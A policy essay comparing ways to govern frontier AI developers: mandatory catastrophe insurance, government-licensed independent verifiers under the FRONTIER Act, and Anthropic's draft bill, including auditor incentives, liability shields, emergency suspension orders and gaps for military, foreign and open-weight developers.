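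Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and finds a fault that adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. If the auditor demands a repair, the developer will switch to another auditor. If the auditor keeps quiet and the accident happens, it will lose its licence, which is worth $100 million. Keeping quiet therefore costs the auditor an average of $1 million a year but preserves its $10 million fee. The licence would have to be worth $1 billion for those amounts to be equal. An insurer that earned the same $10 million from a $2 billion policy would lose an average of $20 million a year by ignoring the fault, so it would demand the repair or a higher premium.

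Weil argues that a liability shield like the one in SB 813 would make things worse because the developer would take only the precautions that earned the shield. The FRONTIER Act shields the IVOs instead. After a catastrophe, only the seriously injured and the families of the dead could sue an IVO, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion of property because of an IVO's carelessness could recover nothing from the IVO. Small firms might refuse the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but this much protection removes a strong reason to be careful.

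Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, and that it earned its reputation while answering to them. Manufacturers can pay for the tests now because the people who buy toasters are usually the ones who might get burned, so they want a mark they can trust. If Weil is right about UL, paid certification could work for AI tools that mainly endanger their buyers, but not for models that endanger strangers.

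Weil considers the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety a better model because insurers, rather than carmakers, fund it. It rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. Insurers care about these ratings because they pay the pedestrians' claims. But a similar institute for AI might take a long time to appear. Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance in 1927, and the institute wasn't founded until 1959, according to CSIS.

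Fathom replies that competing verifiers would be accountable for real-world results because the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This gives the IVO a good reason to put every fault in writing, whereas lawyers often told data-breach investigators to avoid doing so.

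The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. Weil objects that a government able to judge the verifiers would need them much less. This overstates the problem, because checking a sample takes fewer people than doing all the work. If five developers were each assessed twice a year, officials who repeated one assessment in five would carry out two a year instead of ten. But those officials would need enough skill to find what an IVO had missed, since catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers do poor work.

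| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Weil's insurance mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the assessor | Commerce Department | Nobody | Insurance regulators, on solvency and conduct |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, through premiums |
| What the assessor risks by clearing an unsafe model | Its licence | Its reputation | Claims up to the policy limit |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The insurer, by withdrawing cover |

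### Letting the insurer hire the auditor

CSIS would combine the two approaches. It wants governments to license IVOs and to speed up work on the standards IVOs check against, so that insurers can find out whether a client's safeguards exist. Weil would also let an insurer hire an independent firm to do its testing. This would spare the insurer from building its own laboratory, and the testing firm would not need billions of dollars of capital.

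Combining insurance with verification works much better if the insurer chooses the verifier. If the developer chooses, it can still look for a lenient verifier, and the insurer then bases its price on an unreliable report. A verifier that works for the insurer keeps its client by predicting claims accurately. The FRONTIER Act would still require the verifier to consider all the harm a catastrophe could cause, including losses far above the policy limit, though the insurer would have little reason to pay for that work.

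Weil wants to amend the FRONTIER Act to connect its audits to insurance, but the amendment would have to change quite a lot. An IVO must be independent of the AI industry, which would rule out Trout's preferred insurer, a mutual owned by developers. IVOs are also immune from nearly "all claims for loss" that result from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Read literally, this immunity might let an insurer that was also the IVO refuse to pay out on its own policy. If the insurer hired a separate IVO, it could not sue that IVO for a careless report.

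The bill also gives the Commerce Department and the Attorney General, but not insurers, access to the full reports. An insurer could demand them as a condition of cover if the law allowed the developer to share them.

### What would the state still have to do?

Weil would have officials set the minimum cover and check insurers' solvency and conduct, without judging which models are safe. But to check solvency, officials must know how likely large claims are. Suppose an insurer sells one $2 billion policy under Europe's rule that insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000 a year, the rule requires no capital for that claim. If the chance is 1 in 50, it requires the full $2 billion. If officials don't know which estimate is closer, they can't tell whether the insurer is solvent. They could require $2 billion in either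 case, but cover would then cost more.

Someone also has to judge which developers are dangerous enough to need at least $2 billion of cover, and revise that judgement as training becomes cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds that bring developers under the Act's rules, but not lower them. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model could therefore escape the strictest rules.

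#### Standards and acceptable risk

Private bodies can write technical standards. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, whose model codes become law when state or local governments adopt them, according to CSIS. Insurers then base their prices partly on how strictly each community enforces the code. AI insurers could similarly write a containment standard, and the government could make it binding on developers.

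How much risk to accept is more of a political question. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Voters may not want an IVO, which the developer pays, to accept that gamble for them. An insurer would be no better placed to decide, because it considers only the claims it might have to pay.

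CSIS concedes that insurers are not accountable to voters and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. It responds that detailed federal rules have often been politically impossible to pass or obsolete once passed, and gives computer security as its clearest example. But cyber insurers imposed few serious requirements until they suffered heavy losses, so this example is stronger evidence that Congress was slow than that insurers were a good substitute.

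#### Stopping a model

If the law required insurance, an insurer could in effect stop a developer by withdrawing cover, though someone would have to enforce the law against a developer that carried on without it. But the insurer would often prefer to charge more. If a risky release added $20 million to its expected claims, the insurer could raise the premium by $30 million and let the release go ahead.

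The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk was imminent. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day.

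Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Cimino says Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. This worry is reasonable, since the Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mowshowitz also worries about abuse, but would have the government stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. That seems right for a model that could do permanent damage before a judge had read the evidence, as long as the order expires soon.

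#### Secret information and second opinions

Intelligence agencies may know that a terrorist group is trying to get help from a particular model. They can't share this with every insurer, especially as an American policy may be backed by reinsurers in Germany, London or Bermuda. A public agency could compare the threat with the model's abilities and give insurers only a rating, much as Trout and colleagues suggest for classified tests. Insurers would have no way to check the rating, so the agency would need to be competent and independent.

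An agency would also have to check the risk assessments that Weil wants insurers to disclose. Insurers already file prices and policy wordings with state regulators, as Weil points out, but those regulators have little experience of judging AI. The AI guidance their national association adopted in December 2023 covers insurers' own use of AI, not their clients', according to CSIS. Weil's objection to licensing IVOs therefore applies to an insurance mandate too, though less strongly, because an insurer has its own money at stake up to the policy limit.

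Obernolte wants a public tester as well as private verifiers. In June the House Science Committee advanced his bill to write the federal testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Developers could pay for such an agency through fees, as reactor owners pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. The FRONTIER Act would charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

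### Lobbying and crowding out

Insurers might lobby against rules that would cost them money, though Trout finds little evidence that they drove earlier cuts in liability. AI insurers would probably resist laws that make it easier to sue developers, because they would have to pay more claims on policies they had already sold. They would probably favour safety rules, as car insurers did with airbags, because requiring better containment, for example, would reduce their claims at somebody else's expense.

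A mandate could also weaken public oversight by making it seem unnecessary. Trout calls this worry well founded and says a full answer would need a separate paper, but argues briefly that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. The threat of government action gives private regulators a reason to take their work seriously, private regulators and the government can share data on incidents, and insurers can try out a rule before the government imposes it on everyone.

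The nuclear industry is evidence for this answer, since it has its own inspectors, at INPO, as well as a large public regulator. But that regulator already existed when the industry set up INPO. AI insurers would start while public testing bodies were still small, and would want to hire the same people. A narrow mandate might fund 60 to 100 specialists, which is close to the whole technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute could easily lose staff to the insurers, because it pays far less than AI companies.

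Legislators could also deliberately crowd out public oversight. Anthropic's draft would override many state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department write standards to replace them, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, but it would create a federal official who could update the requirements. Congress could require developers to buy insurance without such restrictions, leaving state laws and federal testing as they are.

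### Developers no policy can reach

Insurers have little influence over a government that builds its own models. People can sue the American government only where Congress allows it, and Congress does not allow claims over wartime combat. Courts sometimes extend part of this protection to contractors who build what the military has specified. The FRONTIER Act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A military laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model without facing the lawsuits that would make an insurer inspect it.

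A foreign developer may be equally hard to sue if it has no property that an American court can seize. Insurance requirements can still put pressure on foreigners who need access to ports or markets. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured tankers, so Iran's exports fell sharply. American law could similarly stop uninsured developers from selling to American businesses or renting American data centres, but a developer that gives its model away online may not need to do either. Foreign insurers might also not scrutinise developers much. According to CSIS, China is expanding AI insurance to speed up the use of AI, which could lead it to make cover easy to get.

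Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it cannot be controlled after its release, even if the developer is American and fully insured. The FRONTIER Act would treat the release of a model's weights as a major change, so the developer would have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk no later than the release. An emergency order would bind the developer, related companies and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who already had a copy.

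An international body could close some of these gaps for commercial developers. Like the nuclear treaties, an AI treaty could set minimum levels of cover and decide which country's courts hear a claim. It could also require members to bar uninsured developers from their markets and to test a model before anyone releases its weights, since people in other countries can download weights released in one.

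None of this would restrain a secret military programme. To restrain one, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, as they do under some arms control treaties, and pay for the inspections themselves.
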